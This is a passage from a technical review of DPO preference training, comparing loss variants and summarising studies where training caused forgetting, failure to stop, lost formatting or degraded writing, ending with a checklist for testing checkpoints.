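| χPO | 0.57 | 51.2% | 48.9% | 48.3% |
| SquaredPO | 1 | 50.8% | 50.6% | 51.0% |

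SquaredPO prevented the decline, but it never made the model clearly better than it was before training. After one pass, SquaredPO's scores on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench were almost the same as DPO's. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings and did not tune them for SquaredPO.

One argument is that SquaredPO protects a falling chosen answer because its multiplier, $\beta/q_c$, grows as that answer becomes less likely. But the rejected answer's multiplier grows in the same way, and it grows more if that answer has fallen further. A simpler explanation is that SquaredPO stops early. At $\beta=0.01$, its loss falls to 0.018 once the rejected answer has lost only about 4.5 nats, even if the chosen answer hasn't changed. DPO needs a margin of 400 nats to reach the same loss.

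The example from the first section illustrates how these losses differ. Both answers are 100 tokens long, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the reference model gives them log-probabilities of −50 and −55. Then either both log-probabilities fall, to −70 and −115, or the first rises to −40 and the second falls to −85.

| Loss | At the start | Both answers fall | Chosen answer rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
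| DPO-Positive, $\lambda=5$ | 0.693 | 6.002 | 0.018 |
| DPO with NLL term, $\alpha=1$ | 1.193 | 0.718 | 0.418 |
| DPO-Shift, $f=0.95$ | 0.693 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| DPO-Shift, $f=0.5$ | 0.693 | 0.313 | 0.079 |
| SquaredPO | 0.693 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Only DPO-Positive assigns a higher loss to a fall in both answers' probabilities than to no training at all. SquaredPO gives both outcomes a loss of almost zero, so any protection has to come from stopping training long before the probabilities have moved this far.

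### The chosen reward in 16 runs of a tool-using agent

Training programs usually log the chosen reward, which is the change in the chosen answer's log-probability, normally multiplied by $\beta$. Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, tested it as a warning sign. Tang trained Qwen3.5-9B to handle simulated customer-service requests from the tau2-bench benchmark, using 161 pairs of actions from the model's own successful and failed attempts. The 16 DPO settings varied $\beta$, the learning rate and the number of updates. Tang gives details for three:

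| $\beta$ | Learning rate | Updates | Chosen reward | Margin | Accuracy on pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 100 | +0.03 | 2.83 | 0.93 | better on airline, retail and banking tasks |
| 0.20 | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 150 | −0.28 | 3.93 | 0.91 | banking score fell to 0.01 |
| 0.15 | $8\times10^{-6}$ | 150 | −1.16 | 5.05 | 0.94 | severe forgetting on airline and retail tasks |

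The worst of these runs had the widest margin and the highest accuracy, so choosing by either measure would have picked a damaged model. Tang concludes that a positive chosen reward was the most useful guide across the 16 settings. The banking drop is small in absolute terms because the model scored only about 0.06 before DPO. It went from solving about six of 97 tasks to about one.

The runs with a negative chosen reward also trained for longer, and one of them had a higher learning rate, so the reward may simply have tracked the amount of training. The chosen reward makes sense as a guide here because the chosen action is often one of very few correct ones. It would have been misleading in other experiments, because chosen answers became much less likely in Razin and colleagues' filtered runs, which still increased refusals, and more likely in *ECHO*'s Gemma-2-9B, which collapsed.

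Tang also found a problem that would not have shown up in any of the logged numbers. The agent used a planning prompt in deployment, but an earlier version of the training data left it out. Training on that version lowered the agent's average score from 0.349 to 0.296.

### Models that forget how to stop

A model ends its answer by producing an end-of-text token. Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) found in *TD-DPO* that DPO made this token less likely where an answer should end. They were training models for therapy conversations with autistic children and wanted to reduce sycophancy, such as agreeing with a child who says that excavators have wings. The two answers in each of their 912 preference pairs differed in as few words as possible.

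To check for the problem, they gave the model a prompt and a complete reference answer, then read off the probability of the end-of-text token. They also let the model continue for 16 more tokens to see whether that probability recovered. After DPO it stayed below the SFT model's level, and the answers became longer and more repetitive:

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Answers without sycophancy | Average tokens | Repeated four-token sequences |
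|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.2% | 9.5 | 0.98% |
| DPO | 86.8% | 17.8 | 4.13% |
| DPO, ignoring shared tokens | 87.9% | 9.3 | 0.45% |
| SimPO | 77.5% | 7.9 | 0.36% |
| TD-DPO | 92.3% | 7.8 | 0.33% |

TD-DPO doubles the weight of tokens in the rejected answer that differ from the chosen one and halves the weight of tokens the two answers share. When Lai and colleagues applied these weights only to the chosen answer, the output stayed long (17.2 tokens) and repetitive (5.28%). The damage therefore seems to come from lowering the probability of shared tokens in the rejected answer. The end-of-text token is probably one of them, since both answers have to end. The rejected answers were also shorter on average, so DPO may have taught the model not to stop early.

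A judge that checked only for sycophancy would have rated the DPO run a clear success. The end-of-text check takes little compute and would have exposed the side effect, but Lai and colleagues ran it only on finished Qwen models. We don't know whether the end-of-text probability drops early enough in training to serve as a warning.

### Longer answers and lost formatting

*CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used DPO to repair two Qwen3 models that SFT had damaged during their adaptation to Cantonese. One model has 8 billion parameters, and the other has 30 billion, of which it uses about 3 billion for each token. After SFT, the smaller model skipped its written reasoning in 64.5% of answers, and the larger one often got stuck in loops while reasoning.

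The pairs were on-policy, drawn from four answers that each model wrote per prompt. Cheng and colleagues ranked the answers by a judge's scores, the language of the reasoning, and length, and required the chosen answer to be longer than the rejected one. DPO raised the 8B model's average benchmark score from 48.99 to 59.18, recovering half of what the model had lost in SFT. The 30B model's average rose only from 61.90 to 64.17, although the model gained almost 16 points on MMLU, largely because it got stuck less often.

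But the larger model mostly stopped following the benchmark's instruction to answer with only the letter of the correct option. It gave only a letter in 99% of answers before SFT, 70% after SFT and 10% after DPO. On questions about Hong Kong law, its score dropped from 89.29 to 77.38, because 29 of its 84 answers didn't begin with a letter and the scoring program couldn't read them.

On-policy data did not prevent this, and the rising average hid it. The bias was visible in the data before training, because every chosen answer was longer and the ranking did not reward following instructions. Comparing the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers takes seconds and would have shown the problem.

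### A large model that needed gentler training

In *Antislop* (2025), Paech, Roush and colleagues trained models to avoid overused phrases, such as the name "Elara", which Gemma-3-12B used about 85,000 times as often as human writers do. Each training example stopped just before such a phrase. The rejected answer was the phrase's first token, and the chosen answers were other plausible tokens.

DPO reduced the banned phrases by about 81% in Gemma, but with a list of 8,000 phrases, the model's writing-quality score dropped from 67.8 to 54.6 and its vocabulary became 26% less diverse. Paech and colleagues' own loss, final token preference optimization (FTPO), suppressed 83% and left the writing score at 67.5. FTPO stops pushing once a chosen token leads by a set margin, and it penalizes changes to the scores of all other tokens. When they raised the margin from 2 to 16, suppression rose to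 98% but the writing score fell to 19.6. This is good evidence that pushing two answers apart for too long can ruin a model's text even when the loss restrains other changes.

Llama-3.3-70B was the largest of Paech and colleagues' three models and the most sensitive to preference training, and it tended to repeat itself. They therefore trained only its output layer, which turns hidden states into token scores. Its writing score stayed within about 1 point of its starting value, but suppression reached only 66%, compared with 89% for Mistral-Small under the normal FTPO recipe. This result doesn't show how Llama would respond to DPO, because they report DPO results only for Gemma.

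Freezing everything below the output layer keeps the hidden states fixed, as Razin and colleagues assume in their proof about single pairs of one-token answers. The proof doesn't carry over directly, because the Antislop data contain thousands of such examples and FTPO is a different loss, but it suggests why freezing these layers might help.

### How Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 use DPO

Two openly documented model families provide examples of working recipes. Tulu 3 started DPO from its own SFT checkpoints. GPT-4o rated a mix of answers from those checkpoints and many other models. Training made one pass through the data, at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ for the 8-billion-parameter model and $2\times10^{-7}$ for the 70-billion-parameter one.

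They also divided each answer's change in log-probability by its length:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\Delta_c-\frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\Delta_r\right)$$

For two 200-token answers, their $\beta$ of 5 is equivalent to 0.025 in ordinary DPO, a quarter of the usual 0.1. Anyone who copies a value of $\beta$ from one loss to the other will train at a very different strength.

Olmo 3 uses the same normalized loss but makes its pairs more simply, by combining answers from a large and a tiny Qwen3 model. The difference in size creates the contrast in quality, so each pair doesn't need a judge. The answers are entirely off-policy, so Olmo 3 shows that such data can work in a carefully tuned pipeline.

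Neither recipe proves that each of its choices matters. The most direct evidence is for length normalization, because a length-normalized loss performed best in Tulu 3's comparison of losses. The low learning rates are also consistent with the damage higher rates did to Llama-3 under SimPO.

### Testing a new checkpoint

No study has tested a complete procedure for deciding whether a checkpoint can safely go through DPO. The steps below combine checks that exposed real failures, and the suggested numbers are judgement calls.

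1. Run every test on the starting checkpoint and save its answers. The evidence for this is strong, because the lack of such scores left several of the earlier comparisons between models unresolved. Compare the lengths of chosen and rejected answers at the same time, and check that the first logged loss is close to 0.693.

2. Do short pilot runs at about three learning rates and two values of $\beta$, using around 30% of the planned training. Mahadik and colleagues found that the ranking of settings at this point was a fair guide to the final ranking, though only for Qwen3 models. A pilot can't rule out a later collapse, because a single token can take over suddenly, as in *ECHO*, so repeat the next three steps during the full run and at its end.

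3. Log the chosen and rejected log-probabilities separately, in nats per token and without the factor $\beta$. Treat a steep fall in the chosen answer's probability as a reason to look at the model's output, not as a reason to stop. The evidence is mixed, and no study supports a particular cut-off. Correct tool calls and mathematical solutions justify more concern than open-ended chat, because they have fewer good alternatives.

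4. Sample answers to about 200 new prompts, with the system prompt and sampling settings that the model will have in use. Measure their length, repetition and failure to stop, then read some of them. This step has the strongest support, since *ECHO*'s models ranked answers almost perfectly while writing nonsense. Reading matters because repetition counts missed the strings of unrelated words that SimPO produced from base models.

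5. Test skills and refusals separately from chat quality. Include problems that need written working, multiple-choice questions, and instructions with a strict format, and count how often the model picks each option. Use both harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. Llama-3's results with SimPO are enough to justify this step. With 200 harmful requests and a refusal rate of 75%, sampling error alone is about 6 points in either direction, so small changes mean little.

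6. Repeat the best setting with at least three random seeds, and confirm that the seed changes the order of the data. Pollanen's Mistral scores varied widely between seeds, and a bug in Li's experiments made supposedly separate runs identical. Three seeds can reveal an unstable setting but can't establish a low failure rate. If one run in five collapses, three runs will all look fine about half the time. How much risk to accept depends on what the model is for, but if any seed loses a skill that the model needs, the cautious choice is to lower the learning rate or train for less time, then test again.
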